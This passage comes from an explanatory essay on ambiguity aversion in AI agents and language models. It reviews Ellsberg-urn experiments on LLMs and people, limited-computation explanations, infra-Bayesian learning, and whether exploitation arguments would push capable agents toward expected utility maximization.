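| The same belief, black wins | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The tester must also swap the winning color, because an agent with a pessimistic belief about red looks ambiguity averse only when red wins, as the last two rows show.

The test needs a few controls to work on a language model. The tester should list the urns in random order and ask about each color in a separate run, so that the model can't copy its first answer. The prompt should say that someone with no stake in the result filled the urn before the model chose. The tester can also include choices between two known urns, with chances of 0.49 and 0.50, to check that the model notices the difference. Without this check, a model that ignores the numbers and always answers "known" would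 look like a maxmin agent.

A model's choice could also depend on whether it sees the urns together. People price an unknown urn much lower when they can compare it with a known one, and language models also respond to comparison. Marks and Vollberg asked two models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various amounts. Doubling the amount raised the strength of the rating by about 12 to 15 percent when each amount came in a separate prompt, and by 83 to 97 percent when all the amounts came in one prompt. Testers should therefore also have the model price each urn in a separate run, because a price gap that appears only when the urns are side by side might not affect an agent that meets an unfamiliar situation with no familiar one to compare it to.

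### Urns that don't test ambiguity aversion

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose among Ellsberg-style urn gambles with different amounts of ambiguity. The study aimed to measure how reliably a model picks the option with the highest expected utility, given its own beliefs and utilities. A high score means the model nearly always picks that option, and zero means it chooses at random. The score does not measure the model's attitude to ambiguity.

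GPT-4o's score fell from about 110 to 52 as the researcher made its sampling more random. Claude's scores went up and down without a clear trend, but the study might have missed a real effect.

The study can't detect ambiguity aversion because its statistical model assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and estimates the agent's beliefs from its choices. Suppose a language model values a bet on red and a bet on black from the same urn at 40 each. The procedure estimates each gamble's probabilities from the language model's written assessment of that gamble, so it could assign both bets a 0.4 chance of winning, although one of them must win. The agent would then get a high score for following its pessimistic beliefs. If the procedure can't fit an ambiguity-averse choice in this way, it treats the choice as noise and lowers the score. Helzner makes this point and says that a test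 would need a statistical model that explicitly measures ambiguity attitude, such as maxmin.

### Histories and words instead of numbers

Agents outside the laboratory rarely see the exact probability that an action will work. They are more likely to see a record of past results or a vague description, both of which leave the true probability ambiguous.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared how 20 language models choose when given stated odds and when given records of past payoffs. Some prompts said, for example, that an option had a 70 percent chance of paying $100. Others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. The researchers gave the same choices to 360 people.

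The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models chose much like an agent that always maximizes average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1 for the leading ones. For the leading conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, the correlation was below 0.5. The conversational models' choices also depended heavily on the order of the options and on whether the prompt described gains or losses. Neither group chose much like people, whose choices had a correlation of 0.14 with those of a payoff maximizer.

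Replacing stated odds with records of past results moved all the leading models away from maximizing average payoff and toward human choices. The shift was modest for reasoning models but large for conversational ones. Records leave the chances uncertain, since 15 wins in 20 attempts could come from a chance of 0.6 or 0.85. But each choice presented both options in the same way, so the models never had to choose between a known chance and an uncertain one. Their choices may have shifted only because they made more mistakes in working out averages from a list.

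A small change to the design would make it a test of ambiguity aversion. One option could have a stated chance of winning and the other a list of past results. An ambiguity-neutral agent that initially considers every chance equally likely would value an option with 15 wins in 20 attempts the same as one with a known 0.73 chance of winning. The tester could lower the stated chance until the model switched to the option with past results, then repeat the test with a bet on that option *failing*. Testing longer records would show whether any aversion fades with more evidence.

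Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, came closer to such a test. They offered models a choice between a stated chance of winning a prize and a chance described only by a word or phrase, such as "likely", "doubtful" or "almost certain". They varied the stated chance until the model chose the two options equally often. The stated chance at that point is a matching probability, although Wang and colleagues interpreted it as the number the model takes the word or phrase to mean.

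The two interpretations predict different values for a bet that the same event won't happen. Suppose a model treats a "likely" win as equivalent to a known 0.7 chance of winning. If the model takes "likely" to mean 0.7, it should value the bet against the event at 0.3. If it dislikes vague odds, it might value that bet at only 0.2, so that the two values add up to 0.9 rather than 1.

A later step in the study would hide this gap. Wang and colleagues replaced the numerical chances in lotteries with pairs of words, and scaled each pair's values to add up to 1. Values of 0.3 and 0.5, for example, would become 0.375 and 0.625. The models' choices still became less consistent, and the estimates of their attitudes to risk and loss changed. It isn't clear how much of this came from ambiguity and how much from the models interpreting the same word differently in different places.

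### Imitation of human text

If language models are ambiguity averse, human writing is a likely source. A model could learn a general habit from the many texts in which people prefer known odds, or it could just recognize Ellsberg's puzzle and repeat the usual answer. Recognition is a serious possibility with the prompt used by Bini and colleagues, which is very close to the original puzzle. Ge and colleagues avoided exact copies of classic gambles for this reason.

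Only a general habit would much affect how an agent behaves in new situations. A tester could look for one by disguising the puzzle, for example as a choice between a supplier with a record of delivering half its orders on time and a supplier with no record.

People tend to favor ambiguous bets when a gain is unlikely, which allows a sharper test of whether a model imitates them. The students in an earlier experiment treated a bet on one of ten colors in unknown proportions like a known 0.26 chance of winning, and a bet on nine of the ten like a known 0.73 chance. A tester could offer a model the first bet against a known chance of 0.15 and the second against one of 0.85. A model that imitated these students would take the ambiguous bet the first time and the known chance the second time. An ambiguity-neutral model would do the reverse, and a strongly ambiguity-averse one would take the known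 chance both times.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback partly explains why newer and larger models gave more human-like answers about preferences. If the people who rated the models' answers disliked unknown odds, they might have favored answers that recommended the urn with known odds. However, all twelve models in the study, including the older and smaller ones, had some training on human feedback, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

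Testing the idea would require copies of the same model saved after it has learned to predict text, after training on human feedback, and after training on problems with right or wrong answers. If the model starts to accept a lower chance of winning to bet on the known urn only after training on human feedback, that feedback is the likely cause. If it already does so after learning to predict text, the habit comes from the text. A better experiment would train two copies on feedback that differed only in how raters judged choices between known and unknown odds.

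The evidence so far is mixed and comes from choices with no ambiguity. Marks and Vollberg found that a model trained only to predict text rated gains as more intense than equal losses, and so did most of the models with further training. This suggests that training on text alone can produce some attitudes. But people in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally, so an attitude that comes from human text doesn't necessarily match what people report.

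Ge and colleagues compared related open models and found that training in mathematical reasoning seemed to be the main difference between the two groups, while other stages of training had little effect. For instance, a version of Qwen2.5 with mathematical training came much closer to maximizing average payoff than the ordinary conversational version. This is weak evidence that human feedback does not play a large role. It also suggests that the trend toward human-like preferences may not have continued once developers began training models to reason.

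However, mathematical training might not remove a preference for the known urn. A reasoning model that calculates the average payoffs in Ellsberg's question will find them equal, so it still needs some way to choose. Even a model that otherwise maximizes average payoff could then pick the known urn out of a habit learned from human text. Only the test in which the known urn has the lower chance of winning would show whether this habit ever overrides the calculation.

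Text in the prompt can also bring out human biases. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of how people depart from expected utility theory and told them to avoid these mistakes. On three questions about risk, the models gave rational answers about 29 percentage points less often than when the prompt only told them to act as rational investors. The documents an agent reads while it works might likewise change its attitude to unknown odds.

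### From stated choices to actions

The argument about control concerns what agents do, but in all these experiments the models only answered questions about imaginary money. In one example from *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned that it couldn't actually receive money and decided to answer that it was indifferent, but then chose the $30.

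A model's reports about an outcome may also be a poor guide to its choices. In the experiments by Marks and Vollberg, most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, but this difference largely disappeared when they chose between options. For the two models tested in every condition, the ratings didn't reliably explain the choices better than the amounts of money did. Whether an agent describes uncertainty as unpleasant therefore might not predict whether it avoids uncertainty.

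A forced choice also differs from most decisions an agent makes at work. A coding agent that doesn't know whether a software library will work can try it, read about it or use something else. It may also have had a lot of reinforcement learning on similar tasks, which would reward it for trying a promising library even if it would choose the known urn in a questionnaire. But a habit learned from text could matter more in an unfamiliar task, where less of the agent's training applies.

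Testers could measure ambiguity aversion directly by giving an agent real tasks and two tools, one with a documented success rate and one with no record. They would score the agent on finishing the task and make it commit to one tool, so that it couldn't gain by experimenting. They would then lower the stated success rate of the first tool until the agent switched to the second. To rule out the possibility that the agent simply expects undocumented tools to fail more often, they would also need tasks in which the agent succeeds if its chosen tool fails, such as finding software that crashes under a certain input.

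The test would be more informative if the agent could also choose to make the second tool predictable, for example by using some of its limited steps to replace it with one that works exactly half the time. An ambiguity-neutral agent that already put the tool's chance of working at one half would have no reason to use its steps this way. The question is becoming practical. Marks and Vollberg note that the trading platform Robinhood already lets customers authorize AI agents to trade for them.

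## Whether limited computation produces ambiguity aversion

An agent might also avoid unknown odds because it can't do the calculations that ambiguity neutrality requires. To treat an unknown chance like a known one, it has to list the possible chances, judge how likely each one is, work out what its options are worth under each, and average the results. This is easy in the standard bet, which has only two possible chances. But an agent that drives a car through a crowded city can't list all the ways other road users might behave, let alone average over them. If limited computation makes agents ambiguity averse, training on average reward may not prevent the aversion, because training can only teach an agent to use the computation it has as well as possible.

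Limited computation clearly causes mistakes, but it is harder to see why they should all go in one direction. Suppose an agent has worked out only that the chance of red in the unknown urn is between 0.3 and 0.7. It knows enough to prefer the bet on red to a sure 20, and a sure 80 to the bet. If the alternative is a sure 45, the range doesn't determine which option is better. The agent could judge the bet by the bottom of the range and take the 45, judge it by the middle and take the bet, or spend more computation on narrowing the range. It is ambiguity averse only if it leans toward the bottom of the range for both red and black. Anyone who argues that limited computation produces ambiguity aversion has to explain why agents would do this.

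### Trouble with combining chances

One explanation for ambiguity aversion is that nested chances are hard to combine. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an urn will hold 30 or 70 red balls out of 100. A bet on drawing red from this urn is a compound lottery, meaning a lottery whose prize is another lottery. All its chances are known, and the overall chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Someone who doesn't do this calculation might think the bet is worse than an ordinary even chance, and might dislike betting on an urn with an unknown mix of balls for the same reason.

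In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) tested this idea on 142 people, using four urns of ten balls each. The first urn held five red and five black balls, and the second held an unknown mix of the two colors. For the third, a randomly drawn ticket set the number of red balls from 0 to 10. The fourth held either ten red or ten black balls, with equal probability. People chose a color to bet on for each urn, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The first, third and fourth urns all give a 0.5 chance of winning.

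Only 23 people priced those three bets equally, and 22 of them gave the unknown urn the same price. If the two habits were unrelated, we would expect only four or five people to price all four bets equally. Of the 114 people who priced the unknown urn differently from the first urn, 113 also priced the three bets with known odds unequally.

These numbers suggest that ambiguity aversion is largely a failure to combine chances, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, someone who sets prices carelessly will fail both tests, which exaggerates the link between them. Second, difficulty doesn't explain all the prices. People who priced the bets with known odds unequally followed two main patterns, about equally common. In one, they liked the third urn least, which makes sense if its eleven possible mixes are hard to think about. In the other, they liked the fourth urn least, although it is the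 easier of the two compound lotteries.

Later experiments found a weaker link between ambiguity aversion and valuing compound and simple lotteries differently. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) tested 115 students in France, 75 of them from an elite engineering school. Of the 17 students who valued compound and simple lotteries equally, 4 were still ambiguity averse, and all 4 were engineering students. Of the 30 who were ambiguity neutral, 17 did not value compound and simple lotteries equally. Only 20 percent of the engineering students were ambiguity neutral, compared with 37.5 percent of the other students.

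The best evidence on whether skill removes ambiguity aversion comes from actuaries, who calculate insurance risks. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, 2023) compared 84 actuaries with 125 social science students. Participants priced bets on the color of a card drawn from each of several decks, and could choose the winning color. The table shows the percentage by which they valued a bet on each deck below a bet on a deck with equal numbers of red and black cards.

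| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, with equal chances | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| 25% or 75% red, with equal chances | 2.3 | 13.6 |
| All red or all black, with unknown chances | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| 25% or 75% red, with unknown chances | 10.6 | 18.1 |
| Any mix of red and black | 19.0 | 19.1 |

Students disliked the compound lottery in the second row, while the actuaries' dislike of it was small and could be due to chance. Yet both groups disliked Ellsberg's unknown deck equally. The correlation between the two dislikes was 0.48 among students but only 0.11 among actuaries, which isn't significantly different from zero. The third row is also hard to explain by limited computation. A deck that is all one color leaves no probabilities to combine, but both groups still valued it less when they didn't know the chances.

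Skill with probabilities thus seems to remove the dislike of compound lotteries but not of unknown odds. The actuaries were also older and better paid than the students, so the comparison isn't perfect. But *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) also reports that most students and policymakers combined known chances correctly when these were simple enough. Attitudes to compound chances were more closely related to attitudes to ambiguity when people had to supply some of the chances themselves.

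### Urns with more possible mixes

If people disliked ambiguity because the possibilities are hard to list, they should dislike large urns with unknown contents more than small ones. An urn with two balls has three possible mixes of red and black, while one with 1,000 balls has 1,001.

Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2023), in *More Ambiguous or More Complex?*, found the opposite preference in an earlier experiment by other economists, in which 116 people compared urns containing unknown mixes of 2, 10 and 1,000 balls. About 63 percent preferred larger urns and only 4 percent preferred smaller ones. The smooth model can explain this because, if every mix is equally likely, the chance of red has a variance of 0.167 in the two-ball urn but only 0.084 in the 1,000-ball urn, so an ambiguity-averse agent should prefer the larger urn.

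Aydogan, Berger and Théroude then ran their own experiment with 84 people and included an urn with a single ball, which can only be red or black. This time 45 percent preferred larger urns and 25 percent preferred smaller ones. They combined these answers with choices between known and unknown urns, and classified 23 percent of people as averse to complexity, compared with 4 percent in the earlier experiment. Some people evidently avoid complicated bets, but most of them will accept more possibilities to get less ambiguity.

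An AI agent doesn't need to list the mixes either. If it has no reason to think either red or black is more likely, it can assign each a probability of 0.5, however many balls there are.

### Doubt about one's own answer

A person who finds a calculation hard may know their answer is unreliable and respond to that. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber call this awareness cognitive uncertainty, in a 2023 paper of that name. They asked people how sure they were about their decisions and found that the less sure people were, the less their decisions responded to changes in probability. Their answers moved toward the middle, which isn't the same as moving toward the worst case.

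Suppose an unsure agent gives a weight of 0.7 to the chance it has calculated and 0.3 to a default of 0.5. It then treats a chance of 0.1 as 0.22 and a chance of 0.9 as 0.78. This resembles the pattern among the students who bet on an urn with ten colors. The agent's matching probabilities for a bet and the opposite bet add up to 1, and in the standard bet it values both urns at 50.

This changes if the default is low. With a default of 0.3, the agent would give red and black a chance of 0.44 each, so its matching probabilities would add up to only 0.88. A trained agent's default would probably reflect how options it couldn't evaluate turned out in training. If those options succeeded as often as other options, the agent would have no reason to learn a low default.

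Abdellaoui and colleagues found a pattern close to the one that cognitive uncertainty predicts. In a separate experiment, 94 students valued simple and compound lotteries with a prize of 50 euros. On average, they valued compound lotteries 0.36 euros less than simple ones when the chance of winning was one in twelve, 1.20 euros less when it was one half, and 2.23 euros less when it was eleven in twelve. Insensitivity explains why the gap grows with the chance of winning. But insensitivity alone would have led students to value the compound lottery more than the simple one when winning was unlikely, and the same when the chance was one half. The gap of 1.20 euros at one half suggests that they also somewhat disliked compound lotteries.

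### A limit on deliberation

Pedro Ortega, Daniel Braun and others have developed a mathematical theory of limited computation called information-theoretic bounded rationality. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) motivates the theory with an agent that can't evaluate every alternative before acting. The agent starts with default probabilities of choosing each action. Deliberation moves these probabilities toward better actions, but each move incurs a penalty, measured by the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the defaults.

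The same mathematics gives a formula for the value of an uncertain situation:

V = (1/*b*) ln( Σ *p* exp(*bU*) ),

where each possibility has probability *p* and utility *U*. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) shows that V rises from the lowest possible utility to the highest as *b* increases, and equals the ordinary average when *b* is zero.

The unknown urn in the standard bet has two possible expected payoffs, 30 and 70, each with a probability of one half. If *b* is −0.05, the urn is worth about 41.3, which is what the average would be if the lower payoff had a probability of about 0.72. The value approaches 50 as *b* approaches zero, and is about 58.7 if *b* is 0.05. A multiplier agent with θ = 20 uses the same formula as *b* = −0.05 if its opponent can change only the beliefs about the urn's contents.

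*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) interprets the formula one way for choosing an action and another way for estimating what will happen. When an agent chooses an action, *b* is positive, because deliberation moves it toward better options. If the agent could choose between an urn with a 0.3 chance and one with a 0.7 chance, a *b* of 0.05 would mean that it picked the better urn 88 percent of the time. With more computation, *b* would increase and the agent would pick the better urn more often. When the agent estimates what will happen, a negative *b* means that something other than the agent selects the outcome and tends to select bad ones. A shortage of computation doesn't imply that this is happening, so the formula doesn't show that limited computation produces ambiguity aversion.

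*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) therefore gives the planner two separate numbers. One sets how far the agent can improve on its default actions. The other is the *b* for its beliefs about the world. A negative *b* makes the agent cautious, a positive *b* makes it explore, and a *b* of zero makes it an ordinary Bayesian agent. The mathematics lets a designer combine any limit on deliberation with any attitude to ambiguity.

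For example, suppose the known urn has a 0.46 chance of winning, and the agent's limit on deliberation makes it pick the better of two urns 73 percent of the time when their values differ by 4. If *b* for its beliefs is zero, the agent values the unknown urn at 50 and picks it 73 percent of the time, whichever color wins. Its limited computation makes its choices noisy but doesn't bias them against ambiguity. With the same limit on deliberation, if *b* for its beliefs is −0.05, it values the unknown urn at 41.3 and picks it only 24 percent of the time.

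An experiment on people also suggests that a fixed mental capacity doesn't determine the sign of *b*. In *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing*, Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2016) showed 16 people 100 balls from an urn with equal numbers of red and blue, next to 0 to 100 balls from a second urn. Whenever half the balls shown from the second urn were red, the two urns were equally good bets. When no balls from the second urn were shown, 13 of the 16 people chose the known urn significantly more than half the time. This preference weakened as they saw more balls from the second urn, as the formula predicts.

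When the options were partly hidden bars instead of balls, the same people tended to prefer the ambiguous option. They may have chosen it because they guessed that the hidden part of the bar was large, not because they liked ambiguity. Either way, Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun acknowledge that their model can't explain why *b* changes with the display.

### Noisy estimates of complicated plans

An agent may estimate a plan's value poorly just because it hasn't thought about the plan for long enough. Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The agent estimates that a simple plan is worth 55, with a typical error of 2, and that a complicated plan is worth 57, with a typical error of 10.

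If the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve, the best guess is closer to the average of 50 than the estimate is, by an amount that depends on the error:

best guess = 50 + (estimate − 50) × 10² / (10² + error²).

This gives 54.8 for the simple plan and 53.5 for the complicated one. The agent chooses the simple plan, even though that plan's first estimate was lower. To an observer, the agent would appear to be giving up expected value to avoid something it doesn't understand.

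But the agent is ambiguity neutral, and betting against the plans would show this. If it received 100 minus the value of the plan it chose, it would expect 45.2 from the simple plan and 46.5 from the complicated one, so it would choose the complicated one. It would also choose the complicated plan if both plans looked bad, such as with estimates of 45 for the simple plan and 43 for the complicated one. Agents usually choose among plans that look good, so this correction could easily be mistaken for a general dislike of the unknown.

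An agent without enough computation to make the correction would instead look as if it were seeking ambiguity. Suppose twenty plans are each worth exactly 50, and the agent estimates ten of them with a typical error of 2 and the other ten with a typical error of 10. The highest estimate will average about 53 in the first group and about 65 in the second. An agent that picks the highest estimate overall will usually pick a plan it understands poorly and get less than it expected. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

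Training on average reward should teach an agent to correct for its own errors, since agents that do so choose better plans. It wouldn't reward overcorrecting, such as valuing the complicated plan at 45 when such plans are worth 53.5 on average.

More computation also reduces the need for the correction. If the agent estimates a plan's value by simulating it, averaging 25 independent simulations instead of using one reduces the typical error from 10 to 2. If the estimate for the complicated plan is still 57, the best guess of its value rises to 56.7 and the agent chooses that plan.

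### Worlds too complex for the agent's hypotheses

The discussion so far has assumed that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on this assumption, called realizability. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) call it unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of that world would take far more computation than the agent has.

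Other agents make the problem worse. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the example of Alice and Bob playing a game against each other. Each assumes that the other's strategy comes from a certain list and looks for a strategy that does well against everything on it. The strategy Alice finds may not be on the list, and if she adopts it, Bob's assumption about her is false.

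Having no true hypothesis often makes a Bayesian agent overconfident, and doesn't by itself make an agent ambiguity averse. Suppose the agent believes the chance of red is either 0.3 or 0.7, but the true chance is 0.52. After 200 draws with 104 reds, the odds in favor of 0.7 are about 880 to 1. The agent now values the bet on red at almost 70, although it is worth 52, and would turn down a known 0.6 chance of winning to take it.

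Infra-Bayesianism, the worst-case learning theory mentioned earlier, is a response to this problem. Its hypotheses can describe the world incompletely. Each one gives a *set* of probability distributions for the results of an action and leaves open which of them will apply. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that can assign fairly exact probabilities to how objects move, but only a range of probabilities to what people do. Like a maxmin agent, an infra-Bayesian agent values each action by its lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set.

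The theory guarantees a minimum level of performance. Let V* be the highest reward per round that an agent could secure in the worst case if it knew the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak describe a learner for one class of problems whose total reward over T rounds falls short of T × V* by an amount that grows roughly as the square root of T. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks toward zero. This holds even if an opponent chooses the probabilities in every round, as long as they stay within the set that the true hypothesis allows.

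This still requires some hypothesis to be true, but a vague hypothesis is much easier to get right than an exact one. If an urn's chance of red is 0.52, the hypothesis "the chance of red is always between 0.3 and 0.7" is true and "the chance is 0.7" is false. An agent using the vague hypothesis would value the bet on red at 30 and take the known 0.6 chance instead, which is the better choice.

The guarantee can also be weak. Suppose the known urn wins half the time, the unknown urn always has a 0.7 chance of red, and the agent's only true hypothesis is the vague one. An agent that always bets on the known urn gets 50 per round and meets the guarantee, though the unknown urn would have earned it 70. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that the chance is always 0.7, both hypotheses are true. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis will do about as well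 as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees, or better. The agent would then learn to bet on the unknown urn, so its caution lasts only where it has no precise hypothesis that fits.

Such learners can even be optimistic while learning. An introductory algorithm in Kosoy and Pathak's paper keeps a guessed set of possible average results for each action. The set starts small and grows when results fall outside it. The algorithm first tries actions for which it has no set, and otherwise picks the action whose set has the best worst case. Because a small set leaves out many bad results, the algorithm tends to overrate actions it knows little about. It therefore explores ambiguity it might resolve and is cautious about whatever its hypotheses leave open.

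Aryal and colleagues built a working agent of this kind for simple problems in which the state never changes. Their agent can average over some of its hypotheses and assume the worst case among others. If it only averages, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. The agent learned to take only the closed box, which is the better policy when the predictor is accurate.

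The designers of these agents chose the worst-case rule for its guarantees, so the agents aren't evidence that limited computation by itself leads to ambiguity aversion. Worst-case reasoning doesn't necessarily save computation, either. Appel and Kosoy's general method is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case in which the rewards and the constraints on possible results are linear. They also showed that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so a fast method for them would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. An agent with little computation might do better with a rough average.

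### Whether more computation removes the aversion

If an agent avoids the unknown because it combines probabilities badly or because its estimates are noisy, more computation should reduce that avoidance. Limited computation is a poor explanation for how language models answer Ellsberg's question, because working out that each color has a probability of 0.5 takes very little. Limited computation could matter more in long, complicated tasks, where an agent can examine only a few of the possible outcomes.

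Testers could check this by giving the same agent different amounts of thinking time, or different numbers of simulations, and repeating the test with the gradually worse known urn each time. If a lack of computation causes the aversion, the agent should switch to the unknown urn sooner when it has more time to think. Testers could also include bets on an urn whose balls are all the same unknown color, which leave almost nothing to calculate. An agent that still gave up reward to avoid these bets would be more like the actuaries, whose skill with probabilities didn't reduce their dislike of unknown odds.

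The argument for worst-case reasoning in worlds too complex to model is more durable, because it depends on how much computation an agent has relative to its environment. Kosoy and Pathak point out that realizability fails when the environment contains agents at least as powerful as the learner. Doubling an agent's computation lets it model the weather or a piece of software more precisely, but helps it much less in predicting rivals whose computation has also doubled. Designers could therefore have a reason to build ambiguity aversion into very capable agents that have to deal with one another. An agent far more powerful than everything around it would have less use for worst-case reasoning. It still couldn't model the physical world exactly, but its errors might rarely affect its choices.

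## Whether a capable agent would keep its ambiguity aversion

An agent might get its ambiguity aversion from its designers, its training objective or human text, and then lose that aversion as it becomes more capable. The best-known argument for this is that other agents can exploit any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility. If that argument is right, any incentive ambiguity aversion gives agents to control the environment would mostly affect weaker ones.

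### The argument from exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the argument, which goes back to the AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It starts from a theorem that an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility when its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
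- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when it is low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same.

The argument goes that if an agent violates one of these conditions, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept one by one and that are certain to leave it worse off. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and a competent agent would avoid such losses, so advanced AI should meet all four conditions.

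Ambiguity aversion conflicts with the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence in Savage's theory. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, that shared amount shouldn't affect which bet the agent prefers.

### A sure loss with three colors

Ellsberg devised a three-color urn to test this principle. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between betting on red and betting on black, and also between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". The second choice differs from the first only by adding a win on yellow to both bets, but many people pick red in the first and "black or yellow" in the second. Dominiak and Duersch used a smaller version of this urn.

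Suppose each bet pays 100 and a maxmin agent thinks there could be any number of black balls from 0 to 60. Someone then draws a ball and tells the agent only that it isn't yellow. The chance that it is red is 1 if the urn has no black balls and one third if it has 60, so the agent's worst-case probability is one third for red and 0 for black.

| Bet | Value before the news | Value after "not yellow" |
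|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 0 |

A trader can profit from the change in the last row without knowing what is in the urn. The agent starts with a ticket for "red or yellow", and the trader offers to swap it for "black or yellow" for a fee of 5. The agent accepts. If the ball turns out to be yellow, either ticket would have won, so the agent has wasted 5. If the ball isn't yellow, the trader offers to swap the tickets back for another 5, and the agent accepts again. It now has its original ticket and has paid 10.

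Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that every standard model of ambiguity aversion leads to trouble of this kind. But the size of the loss depends on the model. The maxmin agent would pay up to 33.3 for each swap. If it knew that there were between 20 and 40 black balls, it would pay up to 11.1 for the first swap and 2.9 for the second. An agent that follows the smooth model with a square-root φ, and thinks 20 and 40 black balls equally likely, would pay at most about 0.47 for the first swap and 0.02 for the second. Exploitation therefore puts strong pressure on an agent to give up extreme ambiguity aversion, but very little pressure to give up a mild form.

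### Bales's objections

Bales thinks the general argument fails at several points. For example, nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of a terrible outcome, but this isn't a sure loss. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also disputes the argument for completeness, though Bales suspects that argument succeeds. Neither objection applies to a maxmin agent, because its preferences are complete and continuous. It violates the condition about shared payoffs, so the trader's two swaps can cost it money.

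The more important objection here is that avoiding exploitation may not be worth the effort. A weakness does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can. In the urn example, the trader has to control when the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and be there to offer the second swap. A would-be exploiter could also lie, make threats or use better information, and these methods work on expected utility maximizers too. Bales points out that company boards survive fierce competition even though they vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences.

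Removing the weakness takes effort that developers could spend on making the agent better at something else. Exact expected utility calculations are also intractable when the agent describes the world in enough detail, although it might approximate them.

The third drawback arises when an AI designs its own successor. Bales notes that a successor with tidier preferences may pursue things that the original agent doesn't want. In the standard bet, for example, an ambiguity-neutral successor would choose the unknown urn over one with a known 0.49 chance of winning. The original maxmin agent values the unknown urn at 30 and the known one at 49, so by its own standards it would have built a worse agent.

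Finally, Bales argues that we can't predict an agent's behavior from calling it an expected utility maximizer unless we restrict what its utility can depend on. Bradley (2015) gives an example involving ambiguity. If *chances* of winning have diminishing value, much as extra money does, an agent can make Ellsberg's choices and still fit Bayesian decision theory. So even if capable agents maximize expected utility in this broad sense, they might still give something up to avoid unknown odds.

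Bales concludes that competition will push advanced AI *toward* expected utility maximization, especially in situations that are common or carry a serious risk of exploitation. Ambiguity aversion could therefore persist in rare and unfamiliar situations, where ordinary training also does the least to remove it.

### Planning ahead

An ambiguity-averse agent can also protect itself without becoming ambiguity neutral, but it has to give something up. An expected utility maximizer always carries out its plans and judges each choice only by what can still happen. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* explains that an ambiguity-averse agent can't always do both unless its ambiguity aversion is limited to certain kinds.

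Siniscalchi favors giving up the guarantee that the agent will carry out its plans. The agent predicts its later choices and takes them as given. When the trader offers the first swap, the agent foresees that it would swap back if the ball weren't yellow. Accepting would leave it with its original ticket and less money, so it declines.

This agent never suffers the sure loss, but it ends up with a ticket worth 33.3 because it can't trust itself to keep one worth 66.7. It would pay to make the second swap impossible, or even to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find it absurd to pay to avoid free information, while Siniscalchi replies that the agent is paying for commitment.

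An AI system might be able to make that commitment easily. If it can edit its own policy, it could add a rule against swapping back. It would then be safe from the trader and still as averse to ambiguity as before.

### Sticking to a plan

An agent with such a rule chooses the best plan at the start and follows it whatever it later learns. It buys the "black or yellow" ticket and refuses to trade it back.

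Training can produce an agent like this without anyone intending it. Suppose the training program scores each policy by its average result over the whole game, from the first swap to the payout, with the least favorable urn. A policy that buys "black or yellow" for 5 and keeps it scores 61.7 whatever the urn contains. One that swaps back whenever the ball isn't yellow scores 23.3 in the worst case, where the urn has 60 black balls and the policy always pays both fees. Training therefore favors keeping the ticket. The trader is a danger mainly to agents that recalculate the worst case at every step.

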